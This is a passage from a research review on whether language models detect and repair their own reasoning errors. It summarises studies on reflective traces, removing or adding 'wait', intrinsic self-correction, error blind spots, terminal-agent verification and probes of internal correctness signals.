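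Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* that DeepSeek-R1's final checks turned only five wrong answers into right ones, and in all five the model had changed the format, not the reasoning. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, corrected none of its wrong answers and made three right answers wrong. Most of the checks largely repeated the earlier reasoning, so they were likely to repeat its mistakes.

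The team then took 62 cases in which one of these two models had failed to correct a wrong answer. It cut each trace after the first wrong answer and used instructions and examples to prompt the model to reflect more fully by looking for the cause of the failure, considering alternatives and adjusting its strategy. This produced the right answer in 43 of the 62.

The result suggests that the models could often repair these errors but did not detect them. It is weaker evidence that richer reflection would help in ordinary use, because all 62 answers were wrong and asking a model to look for the cause of a failure hints that there was one. The experiment doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would spoil. Chen and colleagues also don't describe a comparison in which the model tried again from the same point without the prompt, so some of the 43 repairs may have come from a second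 attempt alone.

Newer models may check their reasoning better. In later tests of MiniMax-M2, self-monitoring was more common in traces that ended in a right answer than in those that ended in a wrong one, which was not the case in R1. Its traces still rarely included attempts to find the cause of an error.

### What models learn from reflective traces

Reflection after the first answer changes little, yet models improve when they train on traces full of it. Kang and colleagues investigated this with a fine-tuning experiment. They took traces from R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times, and made six copies of each, cutting the first copy after the first candidate answer, the second after the second, and so on. The model that wrote the trace then added a short conclusion to each copy so that it did not end abruptly.

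This gave six training sets for each source. The team kept every set at 28 million tokens, so the set with one candidate per trace covered 6,754 problems and the set with six covered 3,405. The team then fine-tuned two small models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set.

With traces from Qwen3-8B, training on six candidate answers instead of one raised accuracy by 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection after the first answer for 0.3, even though the models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace. With traces from R1, accuracy rose by 3.8 points, with 2.65 from better first answers and 1.15 from reflection.

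Kang and colleagues suggest that training on reflective traces exposes the model to several routes to the same answer, and that this variety helps it solve new problems at the first attempt. The models may also have learned from these traces to check their work, and applied this to steps before their first answer. But their reasoning before the first answer did not get longer, which is some evidence against this explanation.

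In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues tested whether models learn to repair errors from examples of repair. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had one trace in which Qwen3-8B corrected a wrong candidate answer and another in which every candidate was right. They built five training sets in which the share of corrective traces ranged from 0 to 100%. The share made no consistent difference. After a wrong candidate, the next one was right only 3.6 to 5.9% of the time, whichever set the model had trained on. In the Countdown experiments of Gandhi and colleagues, adding backtracking to the training data did help, but only through the reinforcement learning that followed. Kang and colleagues did no reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

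The effect of reinforcement learning (RL) was examined separately by comparing two released models with the versions from which their RL had started. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points in first-answer accuracy and 0.1 from later reflection. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 and 0.3. On these figures, RL hardly improves final checks, but first-answer accuracy depends on everything the model writes before that answer, including its local checks.

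### Before the first answer

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied these earlier checks by turning traces into graphs. They divided each trace into steps, usually single sentences, and drew labelled links between them, for example from a step to a later one that contradicts it. Humans annotated 31 traces to establish the scheme, and language models then annotated 1,260 traces by five models, three of them reasoning models. The questions came from competition mathematics, science and debating.

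The graphs contained an average of 19.1 local checks and 6.1 final-answer checks per trace, so the usual studies of post-answer reflection do not cover about three quarters of the checking.

Some local checks led the model to contradict or explicitly correct an earlier step. A judge model rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of their replacements as valid. Many corrections therefore replaced steps the judge had accepted. Some of these corrections were probably unnecessary, but a valid step can still need replacing if it follows from a false premise. According to the graphs, 20% of the replacements contributed to a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals.

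The models' comments on their own work were also an informative but unreliable sign of whether a step was correct. Steps that received a positive comment, such as "looks good", were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps with an uncertain comment and 45.6% for steps with a negative one.

Many errors don't make the final answer wrong, even if the model never repairs them. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of faulty steps had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. Another 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still correct, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. Counting the errors that checks miss would therefore overstate how much those errors reduce accuracy.

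The main weakness of this evidence is that the links describe how the text reads, and a later step can appear to use a correction without depending on it. Lee and colleagues compared their links with a more direct measure of dependence, for which they blocked the model's access to one step and recorded how much its predictions for a later step changed. This measure did not predict their links significantly better than a rule that connects each step to its nearest neighbours. The team's conclusion that local corrections lead the model to the right answer is plausible, but the graphs alone can't prove it.

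Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, distinguish corrections by what triggers them. *Reactive* corrections follow a visible problem, such as a contradiction or a failed test, while *proactive* corrections start from doubt before any error is visible. The difference matters because many errors never become visible. If a model writes 17 × 24 = 398 instead of 408 and then uses 398 correctly, the later steps may all look right.

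Researchers used GPT-5 to search for traces in which a model made an error, corrected it and reached the right answer. In four reasoning models, 22 to 35% of these corrections were proactive, meaning that no visible problem prompted them. Six models without reasoning training corrected themselves and reached the right answer in fewer than 1% of 4,800 generations, mostly in response to a visible problem.

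On average, only 24.4% of proactive doubts occurred when the model was on a wrong path, and the larger models were no more precise than the smaller ones. Kim and colleagues argue that an imprecise signal is still better than none, because an error with no visible symptoms would otherwise remain. That seems right during training, where a needless recheck doesn't reduce the reward as long as the model keeps its right answer and stays within the length limit. The argument is weaker for users, who pay for the extra tokens.

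### The same repair, counted twice

Kang and colleagues' results, which seem to show that checking is nearly useless, can be compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that it is effective, because Kang and colleagues start counting only at the first answer. Suppose a model working out 17 × 24 + 92 starts by miscalculating 17 × 24 as 398. Kang and colleagues would count its correction of that mistake only if it came after the first answer.

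| | Repair before the first answer | Repair after the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | "398. Wait, 340 + 68 = 408. So 408 + 92 = 500." | "398 + 92 = 490. Wait, 340 + 68 = 408. So it is 500." |
| First candidate | 500 | 490 |
| Final answer | 500 | 500 |
| How Kang and colleagues count it | a correct first answer | a corrective reflection |
| Accuracy reward | 1 | 1 |

In the left-hand trace, the model found and repaired a mistake, but the statistics record only that its first answer was right. If the model then writes "let me double-check" and gets 500 again, the statistics also count a confirmatory reflection. A model that repairs more errors during its reasoning leaves fewer for its final checks to find.

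Errors that remain in the first answer are likely to be harder to find because they have already survived any local checks. They are more likely to be errors the model can't detect, such as a misreading of the question. Final checks would then have a low success rate even if the model checked its work as thoroughly at the end as it did earlier.

The 7.7-point rise in first-answer accuracy from reinforcement learning (RL) could mean that the model made fewer mistakes, or that it repaired more of them before answering. The injected-error test gives some support to the second explanation, since RL made OLMo-3's markers more sensitive to a mistake in the middle of a solution. But the test used a different model and did not measure repairs. None of these studies measures how much of first-answer accuracy comes from local repair. To measure that, researchers would have to prevent the repairs without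 disturbing the rest of the reasoning. The closest experiments so far have mostly targeted the words that introduce repairs.

### Removing and adding "wait"

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, stopped models from writing "wait" and similar words. Their method, NoWait, lowers the score of every banned token so much that the model almost never produces it. The banned words include "hmm", "alternatively", "check" and "verify", as well as ordinary words such as "but" and "now".

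| Model | AMC 2023 accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | AIME 2025 accuracy (%) | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 16 to 31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 23 to 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 13 to 16% |

Accuracy on these tests changed little or improved, and the traces became shorter. The results were less favourable on questions with images, where Kimi-VL lost 7.25 points on one benchmark while its traces shrank by 60%.

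Wang and colleagues point out that NoWait does not stop self-reflection. It bans a marker but leaves the model free to check in other words, so the results do not show that the models did well without checking. In one trace, Qwen3-32B still noticed that a solution of its equation was not a valid answer and discarded it.

Kim and colleagues got a different result when they banned nine expressions of doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", in two distilled R1 models. Accuracy dropped by around 10%, although the models sometimes expressed doubt in other ways. The two lists overlap but are not identical, and the models were trained differently. The three in the table had gone through reinforcement learning, while the distilled models learned to check by copying R1's text. The distilled models may depend more on the particular words that introduced checks in that text, but testing this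 properly would require banning the same list in both kinds of model.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to remove the habit of expressing doubt, not just some of the words. They told each model to reason without expressing doubt, collected 800 of its correct traces and fine-tuned it on them. On AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 model fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter one from 50.0% to 30.0%. These losses are large even for a test of 30 problems. But Kim and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on 800 of their ordinary traces, so some of the loss may come from the fine-tuning itself. The instruction may also have removed the checks along with the doubt, in which case the experiment shows that checking matters but gives little evidence about the effect of the words.

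The opposite test is to add the word "Wait". Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning traces. When the model was about to stop reasoning, they could make it continue by suppressing the stop and appending "Wait". This raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. The gain is not necessarily due to the word, because the extra "Wait" also gave the model more room to work.

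Kim and colleagues included a better control. They cut off failed attempts by two Qwen3 base models at 20, 50, 80 or 90% of their length and let the model continue, either after a short added phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" or with nothing added. The runs without a phrase served as the control, because a model sometimes succeeds just by continuing again from an earlier point. At the 90% mark, these runs almost never recovered, while runs with a phrase still sometimes did. Overall, adding a phrase recovered around 15% of the failures. Even "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right", which contains no request to look again, led to recoveries.

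This shows that a few words of doubt can prompt a base model to find and repair some errors it would otherwise leave uncorrected. However, the researchers added doubt only to attempts they knew had failed. A model working alone doesn't know which attempts have failed, and when its own doubts are wrong three times out of four, it also matters how often doubt makes it turn a correct attempt into a wrong one.

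The suppression tests show that a model can check its work without the usual markers, and the insertion tests show that a marker can start a useful check. A drop in accuracy after suppression is harder to interpret because banning common words may also disrupt reasoning unrelated to checking. Neither kind of test shows whether the model uses the result of a check.

### Checks that the model ignores

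Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested this by changing the numbers in a trace. They take one step, make small random changes to its numbers, and ask the model for its answer immediately after that step. They then measure how much the change affects the probability of the answer the model gave originally. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps also changed. The True-Thinking Score of the step is the average size of the two effects:

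score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

The second measurement is important for checks because their purpose is to catch errors in earlier steps. In an invented example, the model recomputes a product that was already right. With the earlier steps intact, spoiling the recomputation lowers the probability of the answer only from 0.95 to 0.94, because the model can still rely on the original product. With the earlier steps changed, spoiling it lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.10. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.01 + 0.20) = 0.105. The check makes almost no difference when the earlier work is sound, but it does make a difference when that work contains errors.

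Steps that score 0.005 or less count as decorative, meaning they look like reasoning but barely affect the answer. On the MATH benchmark, these made up nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one example, the team changed the numbers in the earlier steps and left a correct self-check in place, but the model still gave the wrong answer, as when a model writes 340 + 68 = 408 and continues with 398.

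The score probably undervalues some checks, because the model has to answer immediately after the step. If a "wait" opens a long recalculation, most of its benefit comes later. Zhao and colleagues also kept most of the accuracy after deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but they chose those steps once the trace was complete, whereas the model has to decide whether to run a check before the result is available.

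The researchers could also influence whether a model used a self-check. They calculated the difference between the model's internal activations on high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added it to the model's activations while it processed a self-check it would otherwise have ignored. With this addition, the model could use the correct result already in its trace to fix its earlier error.

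## Self-correction of finished answers without outside feedback

The checks discussed so far happen while the model is still reasoning. A user can also ask the model to review its finished answer. Researchers call the revision intrinsic self-correction if the request includes no new information, such as a test result, a search result, or a hint that the answer is wrong. Whether it helps depends on how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

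### Repairs and harm

Revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Let p be the share of first answers that are right. The repair rate r is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate h is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × h

so revision helps only if (1 − p)r is larger than ph.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 80% right (p = 0.8). On review, it corrects 20% of its wrong answers (r = 0.2) and makes 6% of its right answers wrong (h = 0.06). It therefore fixes 40 of the 200 wrong answers but spoils 48 of the 800 right ones, and accuracy falls from 80% to 79.2%.

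The more accurate a model is, the larger r must be relative to h for revision to help, because there are fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil. At 50% accuracy, r must be larger than h. At 80% it must be more than four times h, and at 95% more than nineteen times. For given rates, revision helps only models whose initial accuracy is below r/(r + h), which in the example is 0.2/0.26, or about 77%. With those rates, a model that started at 70% would gain 1.8 percentage points.

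A model that ignores its first answer and produces another of the same quality will, on average, be right just as often as before. To improve, a model must either change wrong answers more readily than right ones or do better work the second time. Only the first requires it to recognise its errors.

### The 2023 result

By 2023 several research groups had reported that language models could improve their reasoning by criticising it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three prompts. The model first answered a question, then reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, and finally answered the same question again with the feedback included in the prompt. It went through at most two rounds of review. The table shows accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday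 knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K: first answer → round 1 → round 2 | CommonSenseQA: first answer → round 1 → round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 75.1 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 38.1 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 79.5 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 → 88.0 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 81.5 → 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0 → 43.5 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 37.5 → 36.5 |

Only GPT-3.5 answered the full sets. The other models answered 200 questions from each, so GPT-4-Turbo's final loss of 1.5 points on GSM8K amounts to three questions. But every model's final score was lower than its initial score on both tests.

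GPT-3.5 lost almost half its accuracy on CommonSenseQA when asked to review its answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, and that the request to review nudges the model towards a different option. The harm depends partly on how the request is worded. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K after one round was 43.5% when they asked it to report serious problems with its answer, and 58.0% when they asked it to verify the answer and explain. None of the wordings they tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 raised accuracy above that of the first answers.

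The earlier successes had relied on outside help. Two well-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so only wrong answers went back for revision. This sets the harm rate to zero, so revision can't lower accuracy. When Huang and colleagues used correct answers this way, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. On a multiple-choice test, sending an answer back also lets the model rule out one option.

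They found two further problems with earlier comparisons. First, when several copies of a model debated an answer, using nine responses per question, they reached 83.0% on GSM8K, but taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Second, in a writing task with constraints, the revision prompt explained the task better than the original prompt. When the full instructions were in the original prompt, first answers scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

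### Finding an error and fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) studied error detection separately from repair. They collected 2,186 traces of Google's PaLM 2 working on five similar tasks, including sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and labelled the first wrong step in each trace, mostly by hand. The human annotators agreed almost perfectly, so the mistakes were clear to people.

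Models had to name the first wrong step in a reasoning trace or state that there was none. GPT-4 did best and was right 52.9% of the time. Making the models reason about each step separately helped them find mistakes, but also made them report mistakes more often in traces that had none.

To test correction separately from error detection, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 which step contained its mistake. The model went back to that step, generated new versions until one differed from the original, and continued from there. This corrected 18 to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. Going back to a random step corrected only 5 to 22%, so the improvement did not come just from trying again.

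Some right answers also changed, because a trace can contain a faulty step and still end correctly. In the object-tracking task, r was 0.439 and h was 0.067. At these rates, a model that started at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The 92.8% figure is probably too low. The estimate of h comes from only 45 right answers, three of which the procedure spoiled, and a model that starts at 99% would rarely reach a right answer through a faulty step.

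The title's claim that models "can correct" errors depends on telling the model where the error is, which a model revising on its own doesn't know. But in simulations where the given location was sometimes wrong, the repair rate still exceeded the harm rate on most tasks once the location was right about 60 to 70% of the time.

### The same error in the user's text

Sometimes a model fails to correct a mistake in its own answer that it would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) showed this by planting identical errors in the model's reply and the user's message. In one test item, a user asks for 1 + 1, and the wrong answer, "The answer is 3," appears either at the start of the model's reply or in the user's message. The model then continues from there.

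If a model corrects the error in the user's message, it has the knowledge to correct it. Tsui measures how much of this ability disappears when the error is in the model's own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, Llama-3.1-8B solved 65.2% of GSM8K problems when the user made the error and 1.9% when the error was its own, a blind spot of 97%. The average blind spot over 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The next table gives these models' average accuracy in per cent on three sets of errors, including when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply.

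| Planted errors | In the model's own reply | In the user's message | In its own reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple questions | 49.9 | 91.0 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K solutions | 18.3 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics, with errors from real model solutions | 20.0 | 62.0 | 50.4 |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Without it, these models tend to stop after stating an answer. Tsui attributes this to their training examples, which rarely include a correction. The median example in five common fine-tuning datasets contained no correction markers, while the medians in two large sets of reasoning traces were 30 and 170.

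Reasoning models generally had a small blind spot or none. The 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 model had a blind spot of 11% on the simple questions. On the other two sets its blind spot was slightly negative, meaning it corrected its own errors slightly more often than the user's. The 8-billion-parameter version still had a blind spot of 49% on the simple questions, so training on R1's traces did not always remove the problem.

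Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models. The two versions of each test item differ only in whose turn contains the error. Tsui averaged the difference in activations between the versions and subtracted it while the model was processing its own error. At a moderate strength, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on its own GSM8K errors from 1.9% to 25.8%, and a random change of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so the word must work some other way.

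The 64.5% doesn't measure how many everyday errors a model could catch. When Tsui took errors that three of the models had made and put them in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct many of the rest. The main test also contains no right answers, so it doesn't measure h, and the blind spot is evidence only about r under favourable conditions.

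### Tasks that give the model something to check

Newer models sometimes gain from intrinsic self-correction, but the gain depends heavily on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz et al., 2026) compared first and revised answers from Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the larger Gemini Pro. One task was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must choose true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula part by part.

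All five models improved on SAT. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini Pro from 97% to 100%. Revision almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. The results were much more mixed on BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning puzzles, and on HLE, a set of expert-level questions.

Stav and colleagues give repairs and harm as shares of all questions. When these are converted into r, the share of wrong answers repaired, and h, the share of right answers spoiled, the same model's rates differ greatly between tasks. On SAT, Claude Haiku repaired 74% of its wrong answers and spoiled none of its right ones. On BBEH's multiple-choice questions, it repaired 20% of its wrong answers and spoiled 38% of its right ones.

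Even when accuracy rises, the model may not have recognised its errors. On HLE's multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku changed 77% of its right answers, yet its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5% because it had few right answers to begin with. DeepSeek V3.1 also changed 63% of its right answers on these questions, but made a statistically significant gain, from 13.5% to 20.0%. This looks more like answering the questions again, with somewhat better reasoning, than like checking the first answers.

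Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy it is to verify an answer in each of BBEH's sub-tasks. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with these ratings and 0.54 with how much reasoning a sub-task needs. On sub-tasks that rated low on both, such as recommending a film, revision left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. The ratings are model judgements, but the SAT results don't depend on them and point the same way.

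Revision can also be pointless when there is no clear test of correctness. In Codenames, a word game where the player gives a one-word clue, Claude Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. No other model did this, so the result may be specific to this model and game.

### Reasoning models asked to revise

A model that has already checked its work during reasoning may gain less from checking it again. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one reason for Gemini Pro's small gain on BBEH's open questions, from 80.9% to 82.3%. The broadest figures for open reasoning models come from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), which tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and judgements of whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim (Corr2Cause). Revision lowered accuracy in 20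 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

The distilled R1 models followed a clear pattern. The figures are accuracy in per cent before and after revision.

| Distilled R1 model | BoolQ | GSM8K | Corr2Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 77.8 → 74.8 | 72.3 → 77.8 | 66.6 → 77.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 85.4 → 83.6 | 54.6 → 59.3 | 82.6 → 83.3 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 87.2 → 87.1 | 79.5 → 86.1 | 80.5 → 81.7 |
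| Qwen, 32 billion | 88.9 → 88.1 | 87.2 → 90.3 | 80.9 → 81.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 87.7 → 87.5 | 89.2 → 90.8 | not reported |

All five models gained accuracy on GSM8K, where a model can redo the arithmetic, but lost accuracy on BoolQ, where it can only reread the passage and may change its answer. Some of the BoolQ losses were tiny, but three Phi-4 reasoning models from Microsoft also lost accuracy there, one of them by 9.5 points.

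The gains are harder to interpret. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had only 1,024 tokens for reasoning on GSM8K and ran out in 650 of 1,319 first attempts. Zhang doesn't establish whether each of the other reasoning models had a similar limit, but if they did, the second pass may have helped by letting them finish. Some starting scores on GSM8K are also implausibly low. Qwen2.5-72B starts at 40.9%, while the older Llama-2 of about the same size scored 62% in Huang and colleagues' test. The largest GSM8K gain, from 17.4% to 43.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, probably includes many problems where the first answer was incomplete or in the wrong format.

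Corr2Cause has a different weakness. Three models from two families all scored exactly 84.77% before revision, which suggests that each gave the same answer to nearly every question. If so, revision could raise a low score just by making a model give the more common answer more often.

Zhang mainly studies how to choose when to revise. Zhang used a small classifier to predict whether a revision was worth requesting, based on features of the first answer such as the model's confidence and whether the format was correct. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised all of them, and 86.0% when it revised only those the classifier selected. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B stayed at its initial 56.1% with the classifier, while revising every answer would have raised its score to 83.7%.

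Zhang calls these results exploratory, since the records don't show that every classifier was tested on fresh questions. The classifiers also learned from answers already marked as right or wrong. The setup shows that a first answer can contain usable signs of error, but not that the model uses them.

### With an environment to consult

Programming agents rarely have to judge a solution by thought alone. A terminal agent, a language model that types commands into a computer and reads the output, can run its program and see whether it crashes. This is not intrinsic self-correction, because the output is new information. The agent still has to decide what to test, and it doesn't know the official result.

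*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten such agents on TerminalBench2.1, a set of 89 tasks. Language models read each record and located the first point where the agent had a complete solution. The team then rebuilt the computer's state at that point, ran the official test on it, and compared the result with the agent's own verdict on its solution.

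| Average over the ten agents | Rate |
|---|---|
| The agent checked its complete solution | 99.5% |
| A reported error meant that the solution was really wrong | 92.7% |
| The agent detected that a wrong solution was wrong | 61.4% |
| A right solution passed the agent's check | 90.3% |
| A solution that passed was really right | 51.5% |
| The agent repaired an error it had detected | 49.4% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the last, and by at least 14.6 points for every agent. None of the studies of intrinsic self-correction found gains this consistent outside SAT.

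Error reports are much more reliable than passes because most first solutions were wrong. The rates in the table fit a case in which about 31 of 100 first solutions are right. About 28 of those 31 pass. The agent detects about 42 of the 69 wrong ones and lets about 27 pass. A pass is therefore right 28 times out of 55, while an error report is right about 42 times out of 45.

The low starting accuracy also makes a gain easier. At 31%, revision helps as long as the repair rate is more than about 45% of the harm rate, and these agents detected and repaired roughly 30% of their wrong solutions. The 25.4-point gain may also include work the agent did before it considered the solution finished, because Luo and colleagues start counting at the first solution that could in principle pass. No agent did the same tasks without a terminal, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the terminal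 output and how much from continued reasoning.

An agent's test can miss a defect, just as the last-digit test misses the error in 17 × 24 = 398, because running a program gives reliable feedback only about what the test covers. Models have a similar weakness when they compare claims with evidence. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Verification Fails* that models often accept a false claim if its most prominent part is supported. Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3% of ordinary false claims about charts, but only 60.6% when the false part was less prominent.

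### What "cannot self-correct" now means

Models in all of these studies repaired some of their errors, so "cannot self-correct" is false as a claim about ability. It is true in the narrower sense that, in many settings, a model asked to revise without new information spoils at least as many right answers as it repairs wrong ones. Whether this happens depends on the starting accuracy as well as on r and h, as these cases from Stav and colleagues' and Zhang's counts show. All figures are percentages except the change, which is in percentage points.

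| Model and task | First answers right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 74 | 0 | 100 | +17.9 |
| Distilled R1 (Qwen 14B), GSM8K | 79.5 | 48 | 4.2 | 92 | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5 | 27 | 2.5 | 91 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 35 | 5.4 | 87 | −1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 20 | 38 | 34 | −0.5 |

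The last three rows show a loss in accuracy, but for different reasons. Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Llama-3.1-70B were much more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one, but they lost accuracy because they had few errors to correct. Slightly less accurate models with the same rates of correcting and spoiling answers would have gained accuracy. Claude Haiku had plenty of errors to correct on BBEH, but it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

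The claim therefore holds best for questions with no separate way to test an answer, such as yes-or-no questions about a text, everyday knowledge and recommendations. It also holds for models already close to their ceiling on a task. It does not hold for SAT, where a model can test a solution without knowing how to find one, and it probably doesn't hold for distilled reasoning models on school arithmetic, though the token limits leave some doubt. On expert questions like those in HLE, accuracy can rise, but the high harm rates give little reason to think the model is finding its own errors.

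These results don't show that revision is the best use of the extra computation. Huang and colleagues found that a simple vote did better than debate when both used the same number of answers. Stav and colleagues made no such comparison, and Zhang compared revision only with keeping the first answer or revising selectively. A few independent attempts might therefore achieve some of the gains since 2023 with less computation.

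## Internal error signals: what the network registers about its own correctness

Most of the evidence so far comes from what models write, which is an incomplete record because a network could register an error without mentioning it, or write "wait" without having registered one. Researchers working with open models can also examine the internal computation, and they have found that it often contains information about whether an answer is right. Separate evidence is needed to show that the model uses this information or reports it in the trace.

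### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. At each layer, a long list of numbers, called activations, represents the token in its context. Two kinds of component update the activations. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so a head at the end of a calculation can fetch a number from the question. Feed-forward units work on one token at a time, and each adds a fixed pattern of numbers, more strongly for some inputs than for others. After the last layer, the model converts the activations into probabilities for the next token.

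A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. Researchers label many answers as right or wrong and train the probe to predict the labels. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The language model doesn't change and never receives the probe's output.

In a causal intervention, researchers change the model's computation and check whether its output changes. They can disable a component or add a chosen pattern to the activations (steering).

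| Finding | Evidence needed | Example after the model writes 17 × 24 = 398 |
|---|---|---|
| The information is readable | A probe separates right answers from wrong ones | The probe rates 398 as probably wrong |
| The model uses it | An intervention on the information changes what the model does | With the signal removed, the model keeps 398 instead of recomputing |
| The model reports it | The trace mentions the error | The model writes that 398 is wrong |

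### Reading correctness at each answer

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on five distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B. They split each reasoning trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then used another language model to extract each piece's answer and mark it right or wrong. The probes used the last layer's activations at the final token of each piece to estimate the probability that its answer was right. Many of the best probes were linear.

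The usual score for such a probe is its AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on competition mathematics (MATH), 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The probe for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored over 0.9 on AIME, though this test had only 104 answers from 25 problems.

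The probes were also fairly well calibrated, meaning about 80% of the answers they rated 80% likely to be right were right. The average gap between predicted and actual rates was 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model and test.

However, the probes do not seem to detect one general sign of correctness. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. Transfer from the puzzles to MATH was better, at 0.74, but the probe's probabilities were off by an average of 19 points.

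Zhang and colleagues' probe could partly predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning and peaked at 79%. But about 77% of this model's answers on MATH were right, so a probe that called every answer right would have come close to that peak. The AUROC is better evidence because calling every answer right doesn't raise it.

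A probe on an ordinary model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did much worse than one on the distilled model of the same size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning traces strengthens the encoding of correctness. But the ordinary model gave only one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 for the distilled model. Other probes also work well on some ordinary models, as the next experiments show, so a readable signal doesn't require reasoning training.

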